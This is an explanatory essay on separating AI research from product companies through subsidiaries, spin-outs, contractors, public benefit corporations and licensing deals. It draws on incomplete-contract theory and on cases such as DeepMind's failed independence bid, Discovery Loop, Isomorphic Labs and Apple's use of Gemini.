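# Separating AI development from a product company: corporate form, contracts, governance and the safety mission

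## What is being separated, and what each side wants

A company that sells AI products can employ the researchers who train its models, move those researchers into a separate company, or pay an independent developer to do the work. Separating AI development from a product company means switching from the first arrangement to one of the other two. Ordinary business motives, chiefly money and staff, explain much of the interest in separation, but with AI, safety is also a motive. OpenAI and Anthropic, the makers of ChatGPT and Claude, both avoided the usual for-profit corporate structure because of worries about safety. According to *The Promise and Perils of Nontraditional Corporate AI Governance* (McDonnell and Rozenshtein, 2024), their theory was that developers who look only to profit will make unsafe choices whenever those bring in more money.

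The *product company* sells the products and pays for, licenses or owns the development behind them. The *developer*, whoever owns it, employs the researchers and trains the models. The *parent* is a company that a research team has left.

A developer can take several legal forms. A subsidiary is a company that another company controls, usually through a majority of the voting shares, though it may also have outside shareholders. For example, the Chinese search company Baidu planned to list shares in Kunlunxin, its AI chip unit, in Hong Kong and expected to keep it as a subsidiary afterwards (Baidu, 2026). It wanted to broaden the unit's financing and make the unit's managers more accountable for results. A spin-out is a new company formed by a team from an existing company, often with the parent as shareholder, supplier or customer. A contractor is an independent company that develops AI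 for a customer under contract. Any of these can provide its work under a licence, which is permission to use something on stated terms without owning it. A licence might cover a model's weights, which are the numbers produced by training and needed to run the model, or only access through the developer's servers.

### An invented example

A hypothetical product company has 100 AI researchers and spends $300 million a year on computing. Its board is considering moving the researchers into a separate developer and buying their work under a five-year contract worth $500 million a year.

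The contract is worth $2.5 billion over five years, and computing would take $1.5 billion of that if the bill stays flat. That would leave the developer $200 million a year for everything else, including salaries, data, offices, safety research and any profit.

### The parties

Separation can let the product company share with outside investors the cost of research that may not yield a product for years. By holding shares in the new company, it may also keep some connection with people who would otherwise leave. Google has reason to want that connection. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Google lost Noam Shazeer, who co-led work on its Gemini models, to OpenAI, and the Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic. When its chief scientist Jeff Dean left in August 2026 to found a company, Discovery Loop, Google's owner Alphabet became a founding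 investor, which gives it a share in what the company builds.

In return, the product company gives up direct control of the researchers. Before the separation, the invented company's board can tell them to drop one project and start another. Afterward, it can insist only on what the contract provides and must negotiate for anything else with a supplier that may by then be selling to its competitors. If its products run on the developer's models, a dispute or a failed contract renewal could also leave it with nothing to sell.

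The developer gains focus, outside capital and some distance from product deadlines. In a *New York Times* interview that Nolan cites, Dean said that working outside a public company leaves room for decisions that are not purely in its financial interest. Investors have lately been willing to pay for that freedom. Singh (2026), in *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?*, cites a count by *The Economist* of 29 new research laboratories that together raised $23 billion over two years, although fewer than 35 per cent had released anything commercial.

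The hypothetical developer would have less room than this suggests, because all its contract income comes from one customer. If that customer withheld a quarter's payment because a model was late, the developer would lose $125 million while $75 million of computing bills came due. The contract's delivery date would therefore put the developer under a product deadline again.

Investors want a return, and it is hard to develop AI without their money. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and hoped to live on donations. According to McDonnell and Rozenshtein, donations fell short, and OpenAI then created a for-profit entity to take investment, with a cap on what investors could earn. Even a company with large revenues may still need capital. *Public Good or Private Gain?* (Lévesque, 2026) cites Anthropic's share-offering documents, which show an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion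 in the first nine months of 2026.

The supplier of computing is often also an investor and a competitor. The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a staff report from the US competition regulator, examines Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and those of Amazon and Google with Anthropic. The FTC put the total investment at more than $20 billion and noted that each cloud company also develops its own models. In exchange, the cloud companies received shares, a cut of revenue, and certain rights of consultation, control and exclusivity. According to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs, the report also found that the developers had to spend large sums on their partners' cloud services, so some of the investment returns to the investor as sales. A cloud company can therefore profit from such a deal even if its shares in the developer never pay off. It also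 has a reason to want more training and more use of the models, even if the developer's safety staff would prefer a slower pace.

It is harder to say which side employees are on. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, disputes the common view among safety-minded founders that employees are allies against profit-hungry shareholders. The economists Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales used the phrase "amoral drift" to describe how companies shed social commitments under market pressure. They had shareholders of public companies in mind, while the chapter argues that the danger at AI developers comes from "superstakeholders", the employees and suppliers who hold large interests in future profits. Its main example is from November 2023, when OpenAI's nonprofit board fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and employees threatened to leave en masse for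 Microsoft. Altman returned within days, and most of the directors who had voted against him left the board.

One episode cannot show that money motivated the employees, because loyalty to Altman or fear for the company's survival would have produced the same threat. McDonnell and Rozenshtein add that engineers who worry about AI risk still like to work at the cutting edge, a motive that has little to do with pay. Staff also don't all want the same thing. The Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) gives two incompatible accounts of the dismissals. One of the researchers believes that OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests, while OpenAI says they broke its rules on sensitive information and denies that safety concerns or speaking out played any part.

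The public also has a stake in the separation, though it is not a party to any of the agreements. People may gain a great deal from AI through higher productivity and new science, but they also bear the risk that a model helps someone build a weapon or acts harmfully on its own. Economists call a cost that falls on outsiders an externality, and McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe AI safety as one giant example. They conclude that a cautious developer does little for the public if its competitors carry on at full speed, so even a perfectly designed separation at one company may leave the overall danger much as it was.

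### Four kinds of separation

Sundar Pichai, who runs Google and Alphabet, introduced Dean's company to his staff as "an independent public benefit corporation", a for-profit company with a public purpose in its founding document. In the same paragraph of his note, included in Pichai and Hassabis's *The next chapter of our AI momentum*, he wrote that Google would stay on as founding investor and cloud partner and collaborate on a framework for machine-learning research. These statements can all be true because "independent" covers at least four separate matters: legal ownership, control of decisions, money, and physical dependence on computing and data.

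Discovery Loop has moved somewhat away from Google in ownership. According to CNA's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises $1.2 billion*, the venture firms Radical Ventures and Khosla Ventures led its first large funding round in December 2026, and Alphabet was among several firms and more than 200 individuals that also took part. The round made Discovery Loop less financially dependent on Alphabet, but Alphabet supplies its computing. Pichai's note mentions neither a board seat nor voting rights for Google, so it doesn't establish whether Google has either.

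Other companies combine the four differently. Kunlunxin would gain outside shareholders while Baidu kept control. Anthropic has its own shareholders and a trust that elects most of its directors, but it buys computing power from two companies that have invested in it and compete with it. Alphabet owns all of DeepMind. The move would change the four for the invented company as follows.

| | Before the move | After the move |
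|---|---|---|
| Legal ownership | The product company owns the models | The developer has its own shareholders, perhaps including the product company |
| Control of decisions | The product company's managers give instructions | The developer's board decides, within the limits of the contract |
| Money | An internal budget | $500 million a year from one customer, plus whatever investors add |
| Computing and data | The product company provides both | The same sources, until the developer finds others |

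Lawyers can quickly change the arrangements in the first two rows. The last row is probably the hardest to change, because few suppliers can provide computing on this scale and whoever runs the product keeps the data about how people use it. A developer that relies on a single computing supplier has to keep that supplier satisfied, however good its board is.

### Charters, duties and incomplete contracts

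A company's charter, called a certificate of incorporation in US law, is the founding document it files with the state. It sets out the company's purpose, its classes of shares and who elects the directors. (OpenAI's Charter, a statement of principles on its website, is a different document.) Directors have a fiduciary duty, which is a legal obligation to act with care and loyalty on someone else's behalf. In an ordinary corporation, they owe this duty to the shareholders, who can vote them out or sue them.

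People can easily overstate how far this forces directors to choose profit over safety. McDonnell and Rozenshtein describe a norm in Delaware, where most large US companies are incorporated, that directors should put shareholder returns first when the two conflict. But courts there also apply the business judgment rule, under which they do not second-guess a decision that directors made carefully and without a conflict of interest. A board can usually defend delaying a risky model as good business.

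The public benefit corporation (PBC) makes that latitude explicit. Directors of a Delaware PBC must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in the charter. Anthropic's is the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of humanity. The form protects directors who want to put safety first but does little to compel those who don't. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* points out that only shareholders with at least 2 per cent of the shares, or $2 million worth, can sue over the balance, and that even then courts defer heavily to the directors. McDonnell and Rozenshtein called PBC status a fig leaf when OpenAI was reportedly planning to adopt it.

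If the invented developer became a public benefit corporation, its directors could weigh the public's safety when deciding on a release. The product company's directors would still owe their duty to its shareholders, and the two companies would deal with each other through a contract.

No contract of this kind can cover every situation. Suppose that in the third year the researchers discover that a nearly finished model is unusually good at breaking into computer networks. The contract fixes a price and a delivery date, but its drafters did not anticipate this. Economists call a contract incomplete if it leaves some future situations open. The right to decide in those situations, called the residual control right, normally belongs to whoever owns the asset. Hart and Sanford Grossman developed this idea in the 1980s, before Hart's work on amoral drift, to explain why firms buy their suppliers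 instead of signing contracts with them.

Before the separation, the product company owns the model and its managers decide what to do about the discovery. Afterwards, who decides depends on who owns the weights. If the developer owns them, its board can hold the model back unless the contract obliges it to deliver. If the contract transfers ownership to the customer as the work proceeds, the developer's board may have no decision left to make, however good its charter is.

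### What a safety mission can mean

Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all say that they exist to benefit humanity. Lévesque compares their mission statements and finds them remarkably similar, although the companies have taken quite different legal forms. She argues that all three end up resolving conflicts in favour of financial interest. That may or may not be fair to each company, but outsiders cannot learn much from wording this general. They can see a company's mission when it does something that costs it money, and there are four obvious candidates for such actions.

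The developer can refuse to release a finished model because of what the model might do. Inside one company, the same managers weigh the danger against the lost sales. After a separation, the developer makes that judgement but the product company loses the sales, so the two will probably disagree about how much danger justifies withholding a model.

The developer can pause training. For our hypothetical developer, each idle month would waste $25 million of computing, assuming the supplier charges for it regardless. OpenAI's Charter contains a more drastic measure. According to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a clause in it says OpenAI would stop competing with a safety-conscious project and assist it, to avoid a race in the late stages of developing artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work).

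Spending on safety research is the easiest of the four to count, but it may also be the easiest to fake, since a company can relabel ordinary engineering as safety research. If the invented developer promised to spend a tenth of its contract income this way, that would be $50 million a year, a quarter of what it has left after paying for computing. It could spend the full amount and still release every model on schedule.

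Finally, a developer can restrict uses, for instance by forbidding customers to apply a model to surveillance or weapons. This depends on the customer's cooperation more than the others do. Once the weights are on the product company's servers, the developer will learn of a forbidden use only if the contract lets it inspect how the model is used.

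## Choosing between a subsidiary, a spin-out and an outside contractor

A developer's power to withhold a model, pause training, pay for safety research or restrict uses depends first on who owns the developer and who owns its models. A product company can choose from about five forms: an in-house unit with some autonomy, a subsidiary, a spin-out, an outside contractor, or a customised version of a model that another company develops for many users. The table starts with the form closest to the product company and shows the usual arrangement under each, though a contract or charter can change almost any entry.

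| Form | Who holds residual control rights | Who bears the cost of failure | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous in-house unit | The product company's managers | The product company | The managers; the unit can only advise |
| Subsidiary with outside investors | The subsidiary's board, which the parent normally elects | The parent and the investors, roughly by shareholding | The parent, through the board |
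| Spin-out with the parent as shareholder and supplier | The spin-out's board | All its shareholders, including the parent | The spin-out; the parent only if it kept a veto or can cut off computing |
| Independent contractor | Whoever owns the model under the contract | The contractor if the customer pays on delivery; the customer if it pays by the month | The model's owner; the customer can also decline to use it |
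| Custom version of an existing model | The supplier for the underlying model, the customer for its own products | The supplier loses development costs, the customer fees and time | The customer for its own products; the supplier until it hands the model over |

A firm can take back any decision right it gives an in-house unit, because it keeps authority over the unit and courts do not enforce transfers of decision rights inside a firm (Ambec and Poitevin 1998, *Organizational design of R&D activities*). An in-house safety team with a veto over releases therefore keeps it only as long as the chief executive allows. Google DeepMind, which tried and failed to gain legal independence from Google, is still in this position. But if one company sells a decision right to a separate company, a court will hold the seller to it.

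A subsidiary falls in between. It can sign an enforceable contract with its parent, but the parent normally elects the directors who would have to enforce it. Outside investors in the subsidiary make it harder for the parent to run it purely for the parent's benefit. But they invested for a return, so they are more likely to object to a low price for the subsidiary's work than to a hasty release.

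The form also determines who pays when research goes wrong. Suppose a training run at the invented company fails and the researchers need another three months of computing, which costs $75 million. With an in-house unit, the product company pays all of it. If outside investors own 30 per cent of a subsidiary, they bear $22.5 million. A contractor that earns its fee only by delivering a working model bears the full $75 million, more than a third of the $200 million it has left each year after its ordinary computing bill, and the prospect of that loss would tempt it to deliver a model it had doubts about.

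A model can also fail by injuring people who never bought it. Shareholders normally lose no more than they invested, so putting development in a separate company limits what its owners can lose. If a court awarded $3 billion for harm caused by in-house researchers' mistakes, all of the product company's assets would be available to pay it. If a separate developer owed the same amount, it would go bankrupt and the victims would collect a fraction. The victims might also sue the product company for deploying the model, but the company would have a better chance of blaming its supplier. Limiting liability therefore gives a product company a reason to separate AI development that is unrelated to safety and may work against it.

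### Who should own the invention

Drug companies faced much the same choice decades earlier and made different decisions. According to Ambec and Poitevin, Merck spent about 5 per cent of its research budget outside its own laboratories in the 1990s, while other leading drug companies spent up to 80 per cent. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole published the best-known theory of this choice in 1994. They applied Grossman and Hart's idea of residual control to research and asked whether the research unit or its customer should own an invention.

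Aghion (2016), in *Incitations à innover*, a lecture at the Collège de France, explains the theory in three steps. First, the developer and the customer sign a contract that can settle only who will own the invention, because nobody can yet describe it. Each side then decides how much to put in, and neither can prove to a court what the other contributed. Finally, if the invention succeeds, they bargain over its value, and the result depends on who owns it.

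If the customer owns the invention, it can use the invention without the developer's consent and keep the whole value, *V*, so the developer expects nothing for extra effort and makes none. If the developer owns the invention, the customer needs a licence and the developer needs the customer's business, so they split *V* equally. The chance of success, *p*(*e*, *E*), rises with the developer's effort, *e*, and the customer's investment, *E*. If both are measured by their cost, the joint surplus is *p*(*e*, *E*)*V* − *e* − *E*. But when the developer owns the invention, each side compares its own cost with only half of the value it adds.

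Suppose success is worth 100. Extra research effort costs 15 and raises the chance of success by 40 percentage points, while the customer's investment costs 5 and raises it by 20 points. If the developer owns the invention, its researchers expect half of the 40 their effort adds, which is more than the 15 it costs, so they make the effort. The customer expects half of the 20 its investment adds, which is more than 5, so it also invests. The chance of success is then 60 per cent, and the surplus after costs of 20 is 40. If the customer owns the invention, it still invests but the researchers make no extra effort, and the surplus is only 15.

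Customer ownership can be the better choice when the customer has more to contribute. Suppose the customer's investment adds 60 points at a cost of 32. Under developer ownership, the customer would spend 32 to gain 30, so it doesn't invest, and the researchers' effort alone produces a surplus of 25. Under customer ownership, the researchers stop but the customer invests, and the surplus is 28. The surplus would be 53 if both contributed, but neither form of ownership gets them to do so.

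Ownership should therefore go to the side whose contribution matters more. Aghion uses this to explain why universities and independent laboratories do most basic research while companies keep applied research in house. Training a new general-purpose model looks more like basic research, and fitting it to a product looks more like applied research. The theory covers only contributions that a contract can't specify, such as how hard the researchers think or how carefully the customer's engineers test a model and report its faults. Computing isn't one of these, even though it would take more than half of the invented contract's money and the product company might supply it, because a contract can specify it to the dollar.

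The side that should own the invention may not be able to afford it. Suppose the research effort is the same as before, but the customer's investment adds 50 points at a cost of 5. Developer ownership now gives a surplus of 70, of which the customer gets 40 and the developer 30. Customer ownership gives only 45, but the customer gets all of it, so it prefers to own the invention. The developer would gladly pay the customer slightly more than 5 in advance for ownership, because ownership would bring it 30. If the developer has no cash and cannot borrow, the customer keeps ownership and their combined surplus is 25 lower than under developer ownership.

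### Evidence from experiments and drug research

*The Management of Innovation* (2017) reports a laboratory experiment in which 576 participants played research units and customers. They behaved broadly as the theory predicts. Ownership affected what they invested and how they divided the revenue. But customers' reluctance to give up ownership to a research unit without cash was less of a problem when the two sides could communicate.

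Evidence from real contracts is more mixed. *The Control of Technology Alliances* (Lerner and Merges, 1998) studied agreements between biotechnology firms and their partners, and found that research firms with more money kept more of the control rights. This fits the theory's account of developers that cannot afford ownership. The theory also predicts that research firms should hold more rights in early-stage projects, when their work matters most, but Aghion notes that funders seem to have received a large share of the rights in such projects in this sample of 200 contracts. He suggests that the need for money outweighed everything else, that drug research is expensive even at the start, or that the sample was too small.

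AI research is also expensive from the start, so a developer without its own money may well lose ownership even where it should have it under the theory. Famous researchers can avoid this by raising money themselves. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, founded AMI Labs, which raised $1.03 billion four months later, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop raises a $1.2B seed to automate research*. A developer with that much cash can pay for computing without signing away its models. The invented company's 100 researchers may not include anyone famous enough to raise that much.

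A customer can also protect itself without owning the invention from the start. In *Contractibility and the Design of Research Agreements*, Lerner and Malmendier (2005) examined 584 biotechnology agreements. Funders worried that researchers would use their money for other projects. When the parties had no specific drug candidate to name in the contract, they more often let the funder end the agreement and keep broad rights to the intellectual property. In Lerner and Malmendier's theory, a termination payment stops the funder from using this right just to get the work cheaply.

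The same clause would suit the hypothetical product company, which can't easily tell whether the developer is using the company's computing power to train a model for someone else. But it would also let the company respond to a safety delay by ending the contract and taking the unfinished model. Even a developer that formally owns its work could then have little power to withhold it.

### What the theory leaves out

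Aghion and Tirole's basic theory covers a single invention. Aghion adds that if one invention leads to another, a developer may hold back information about the earlier one for fear that the customer will compete with it on the later one. An AI developer in that position would have a reason to withhold as much as it can about how a model works, including facts the customer needs to use it safely.

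Researchers also know more than anyone else about what they have made. Ambec and Poitevin built a separate theory around this and found a weakness in each form. In house, the firm and its researchers are tempted to renegotiate once the researchers have reported how good the invention is. An independent developer may secretly agree with its customer to understate the size of the project in order to repay its outside financier less. Independence works better overall if inventions that cost more to bring to market are also more profitable, and in-house research works better if they are less profitable. If the most capable AI models are also the hardest to finish, this favours an independent developer, but only on commercial grounds.

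For a safety mission, the theory's most serious omission is harm to outsiders, since it counts only what the developer and the customer gain. In the original example, developer ownership gave a surplus of 40 and customer ownership gave 15. If every success also does 70 worth of damage to other people, the ranking changes. Under developer ownership, success is 60 per cent likely, so the expected damage is 42 and there is a net loss of 2. Under customer ownership, success is 20 per cent likely, so the expected damage is 14 and there is a net gain of 1. Developer ownership is still better for the two parties, but it is worse overall because it produces more inventions and therefore more damage.

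The ranking here reverses only if the damage exceeds 62.5 for a success worth 100. But whatever the damage, neither side has a financial reason to behave differently, because neither pays for it. The theory also has no stage at which someone can examine the finished invention and decide not to release it.

The researchers also do not choose between making an invention more valuable and making it safer. In the same lecture, Aghion describes work by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom on people who have several tasks and are paid for performance. They concentrate on whatever is easiest to measure. A half share in a model's commercial value is strong performance pay, but it does not reward anyone for finding a reason to delay the model.

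Researchers may still care about safety for its own sake, and independence gives them more room to act on that. Similarly, Aghion, Dewatripont and Stein (2008) argued that universities can hire scientists more cheaply than firms can, but that the scientists may choose projects that interest them and have little immediate economic value. A firm can use its control rights to direct them to the most profitable work. Which arrangement is better depends on how far the research is from the market. Safety research often has little immediate commercial value, so managers with full control might cut it. Researchers free to choose might do more of it, or they might prefer to build a more capable model.

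### Isomorphic Labs, Discovery Loop and Apple

Alphabet chose a subsidiary for drug discovery. It formed Isomorphic Labs out of Google DeepMind in 2021 to commercialize AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures (Bloomberg, *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design*, 2026). On 31 March 2025, Isomorphic Labs (2025) announced its first outside funding, a $600 million round led by the venture firm Thrive Capital. On 12 May 2026, Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced another $2.1 billion, again led by Thrive, and named the other investors as Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, Abu Dhabi's MGX, Singapore's Temasek and the UK Sovereign AI Fund.

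The outside money has probably not made Isomorphic much more independent of Alphabet. Three of the seven named investors belong to Alphabet, including its investment arms GV and CapitalG. Demis Hassabis runs Isomorphic and is also Google DeepMind's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside*. Alphabet's remaining stake and the outside investors' voting rights do not appear to be public, so it is hard to tell whether anyone could overrule Alphabet.

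Isomorphic, an Alphabet subsidiary, also works as an outside developer for the drug makers Novartis and Eli Lilly. Garfinkle (2025), in *Demis Hassabis on Isomorphic's $600 million raise, AI, and healthcare's future*, describes these partnerships as a source of the data Isomorphic needs. The invented company could likewise let its researchers take on other customers while it kept a majority of the developer's shares. The developer would then depend less on one contract, but the product company could still order a release.

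Discovery Loop is further from its parent. Jeff Dean and three colleagues launched it on 5 August 2026 as a Delaware public benefit corporation, according to Wilson Sonsini (2026), the law firm that advised them. PYMNTS's *Google's Longtime AI Strategist Leaving to Launch Own Company* (2026) reports that one of the founders, Sanjay Ghemawat, told the *Wall Street Journal* that Google had built its infrastructure for search, advertising and consumer apps, and that research needed something very different. The founders still get their computing from Google, so the freedom they gained by leaving was to design their own systems on top of it.

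The company closed its $1.2 billion seed round in December without disclosing a valuation, though Stanciuc cites an August report of talks at around $10 billion. At that valuation, the round's investors together would have bought roughly a tenth of the company. Alphabet's stake would be smaller, unless it also received shares on other terms as a founding investor. The price Alphabet charges the company for computing and any licensing rights Alphabet has are not public either.

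Public benefit status does not by itself give a company a safety mission. In Discovery Loop's launch announcement, Jeff Dean describes the mission as automating machine learning, science and engineering "to accelerate discoveries and progress" (excerpted in Jacobs and Dean, *Jeff Dean on Launching Discovery Loop*). If the charter has similar wording, the directors could cite that benefit as a reason to go faster. The company has already run more than 5,000 loops in which AI agents work on improving its models and infrastructure, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Ex-Google chief scientist Jeff Dean's AI startup Discovery Loop raises US$1.2 billion* (2026).

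Discovery Loop is an imperfect precedent for the invented company in another respect. It has 43 people, who began by "acting as their own first customer", according to Radical Ventures' *Discovery Loop*. Google kept its Gemini models and most of the people who build them, so it would still have models for its products if Discovery Loop delayed a release. The invented company would move all 100 researchers and then depend on what they delivered.

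Apple bought a model from an outside supplier. In a joint statement on 12 January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement to base the next generation of Apple's own models on Gemini and Google's cloud technology (Google, 2026). Products including the Siri voice assistant will use these models. Apple's AI features would continue to run on its devices and on Private Cloud Compute, its system of servers for AI requests. *Apple's Siri AI will be powered by Gemini* (Engadget, 2026) notes earlier reports that Apple was considering OpenAI and Anthropic as suppliers.

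Apple and Google did not disclose the terms of their AI deal, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, Google Confirm Multiyear Deal for AI Technology, Siri* (2026), though Bloomberg had earlier reported that Apple planned to pay about $1 billion a year. *Apple's Foundation Models Will Be Gemini* notes that they published no technical details either. Outsiders therefore don't know who owns the adapted models, whether Google can inspect how Apple uses them, or whether Google could withdraw a model after finding a danger in it. If Apple holds a copy of the weights, Google would probably need Apple's cooperation to withdraw the model.

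Apple's money gives it little influence over Google's research. PYMNTS reports that Google's cloud business had a $514 billion backlog of orders in mid-2026, so Google could afford to lose Apple's $1 billion a year if it thought a model too dangerous to hand over. The hypothetical developer could not afford to lose the fee from its only customer. But Google also sells its own products built on Gemini, so holding a model back would usually cost it far more than Apple's fee.

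Buying a model this way would let the invented company avoid most of the difficulties of a separation. It would not have to move any researchers, and it could change suppliers when the agreement ended. But it would have to accept the supplier's decisions about how to train the underlying model and how much safety research to do. As one customer among many, it would have little power to change either.

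## Leaving the parent company: consent, people, intellectual property and computing

A company that wants its own separate AI developer, instead of buying AI from a supplier like Google, usually has to take a research team out of an existing business. The researchers can resign, but the parent owns their code, models and computers, so they can leave as a working laboratory only if the parent agrees. DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, spent about six years seeking that agreement and never got it. The fullest account is Sebastian Mallaby's *The Infinity Machine*, a 2026 history of DeepMind that *Colossus* magazine excerpted.

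### DeepMind's negotiations with Google

DeepMind gave up its independence because it needed money. Peter Thiel, an early backer, had stopped investing by late 2012, partly because the company had become too expensive, according to a LessWrong *Book review* of Mallaby's history. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder and chief executive, was unenthusiastic about joining Google but disliked spending his time on fundraising. Google paid a reported $650 million, according to ETV Bharat's *Google-Parent Alphabet Shakes Up AI Division, Demis Hassabis Becomes Company's Chief Scientist* (2026).

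As part of the deal, Google promised to set up an ethics board to oversee how it used DeepMind's technology. *DeepMind reportedly lost a yearslong bid to win more independence from Google*, techyes' reproduction of a 2021 article from *The Verge*, cites a report in *The Economist* that this board would own any artificial general intelligence DeepMind created. Outsiders never learned exactly who sat on the board or what it could do.

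The board's first meeting, in 2015, was a failure. Elon Musk was among the outsiders involved, and by the end of that year he had co-founded OpenAI to compete with DeepMind. Anyone choosing outside overseers for an AI developer will probably have the same problem, because people who know enough to judge the work often have a stake in a competitor.

DeepMind's founders then tried to change who controlled the company. In Mallaby's account, they proposed a board with three members from DeepMind, three from Alphabet and three independents. Either side would have needed two of the independents to win a contested vote, so it would have mattered a great deal who appointed them. Alphabet could have lost such a vote while still funding DeepMind.

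The talks produced a term sheet in 2016. A term sheet summarises a deal's main points before lawyers write the full contract, and it is usually not binding. Sundar Pichai, who had become Google's chief executive in 2015, objected that AI was central to Google's products. Better financial terms would not easily have answered this objection, because Google would still have depended on an outside company for something it needed. Isomorphic Labs did not raise this problem, because Google's products did not depend on drug discovery.

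The founders also wanted DeepMind to become what they called a "global interest company", in the form of a company limited by guarantee. British charities and clubs often use this form. Such a company has no shares, but it has members, who promise to pay a small fixed sum if it fails and who normally choose its directors. Nobody could have bought control of DeepMind on the stock market or demanded a dividend. But DeepMind also couldn't have sold shares to raise money, so it would have needed gifts, loans, or a subsidiary that people could invest in.

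They set out to raise $5 billion in outside funding. LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman pledged $1 billion, and lawyers and bankers spent three years trying to persuade Google to let DeepMind go, according to Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026). In 2019, DeepMind lost £477 million (about $660 million), more than Google had reportedly paid for the company. At that rate, Hoffman's pledge would have lasted 18 months and the full $5 billion about seven and a half years. The money would probably have run out sooner, since losses were rising and DeepMind earned its revenue from other Alphabet companies.

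Another proposal was to split DeepMind's research from its applied work, which in principle would have let Google keep the part its products needed. Aghion and Tirole's theory supports this split, since it favours independent ownership for basic research and in-house ownership for applied research. But work on a general-purpose model is both basic and applied. Google could not have built products on DeepMind's best models without access to the research that produced them, and the researchers would have wanted to know how those models behaved in use.

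In late April 2021, Hassabis told DeepMind's staff on a video call that Google had called off the talks, according to Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent* (2021), which quotes the *Wall Street Journal*. He also said that an ethics board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review DeepMind's research and its uses. Under the founders' earlier proposal, Alphabet would have held a third of the seats.

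Google told DeepMind that independence made no sense after all the money Google had invested, according to techyes. DeepMind's public statement described the talks as a discussion of "different structures within the Alphabet group" and said it still had operational autonomy. This understated the plan, which had a billion-dollar outside backer. Most of what is known about the negotiations comes from people on DeepMind's side, and Google may have taken the plan less seriously than they did.

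### After the talks

DeepMind's remaining autonomy depended on Google's goodwill, and Google has since integrated the laboratory more closely into the company. In April 2023, it merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI research group, to "significantly accelerate" progress (Alba and Love, 2023, *Playing catch up in A.I., Google merges its DeepMind and Brain research*). In August 2026, Hassabis stepped down as chief executive and became chairman. Google did not appoint another chief executive, and DeepMind's chief technology officer, Koray Kavukcuoglu, took over daily operations as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai.

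*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that three DeepMind engineers said Google was partly absorbing the laboratory. One called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google denied that power was moving to its California headquarters and said DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy. The engineers were anonymous and unhappy, so their view may not be typical. But DeepMind no longer has its own chief executive, and its new head works in California.

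A dispute over military work had already shown how little say DeepMind's staff had. In April 2026, according to Nolan, Google let the Pentagon run Gemini on classified networks for any lawful purpose. More than 580 Google employees, including senior researchers at DeepMind, asked Pichai in an open letter to reconsider, and in May a group in London began trying to form a union. In June, Alex Turner, who had worked on DeepMind's safety team for more than two years, resigned over the deal.

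An independent DeepMind could have decided for itself whether to allow such uses if it had kept ownership of its models, though it might still have allowed them. Nolan notes that OpenAI signed a similar agreement, while Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. The Pentagon then labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products.

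### Why the founders could not simply walk out

DeepMind's founders could have resigned and started again without Google's permission, but their employment terms would have made this slow. Senior researchers often have long notice periods and unvested shares, which they lose if they leave before a set date. They may also have signed a non-compete clause, which bars them from working for a rival for some months. English courts enforce these clauses if they are reasonable, while California enforces almost none of them. A company may therefore find it much easier to keep researchers in London than in Mountain View.

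Non-solicitation clauses are a bigger obstacle to moving a whole team. They forbid departing employees from recruiting former colleagues for a period, so a founder bound by one can leave but cannot then offer the team's researchers jobs. The researchers may still apply on their own initiative, though the parent company may suspect that someone invited them.

Employees who left DeepMind would have had to leave their work behind, because in Britain and the United States an employer generally owns the code and inventions its employees produce as part of their jobs. Researchers can take their skill and general knowledge with them, but not model weights, private data or the records of failed experiments, which may save a competitor months of work. DeepMind had also built its systems to run on Google's AI chips, so a new laboratory would have had to rent those chips from Google or adapt to another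 company's.

Leaving without the parent company's consent has become easier since 2021 because investors now give well-known researchers a billion dollars or more to start new companies, as they did for Discovery Loop. This gives researchers more leverage in negotiations with a parent. But researchers who leave separately for different companies don't preserve the laboratory or its mission, and their former employer can replace them and continue its work.

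### The transfer checklist

If the invented product company's board, unlike Google's, agrees to let its researchers leave, it should commit to this in a binding separation agreement, since it could abandon a term sheet as Google did. The company may also need permission from its suppliers and lenders. Suppliers of data, software and computing often forbid a customer to transfer its rights, and lenders may object to the company giving away valuable assets.

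The agreement has to settle five matters. The last column shows roughly what happens if nobody deals with them.

| Matter | Decision to make | Result if nobody decides |
|---|---|---|
| Staff and equity | Who moves, and who replaces the shares they lose | In the US, people move only if they accept new jobs, and they lose unvested shares |
| Existing intellectual property | Whether the developer owns it or uses it under licence | The product company keeps it, and the developer has no clear right to use it |
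| New work | Who owns unfinished projects and models built from older ones | The developer probably owns what its staff create, but the two companies argue about anything built on earlier work |
| Weights, data and security | Which copies each company keeps, and who may see them | The product company keeps everything |
| Computing | How long the product company supplies it, and when it may stop | The product company can stop at any time |

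The product company should keep some of its 100 researchers so that it can still test the models it receives and tell whether a delay is justified. Suppose that 80 move to the developer and 20 stay, and that 10 of the 100 work on safety. Both companies need some of those 10, because the developer must be able to examine its own models and the product company would otherwise depend on its supplier's assurances. The developer will probably have to hire more safety researchers.

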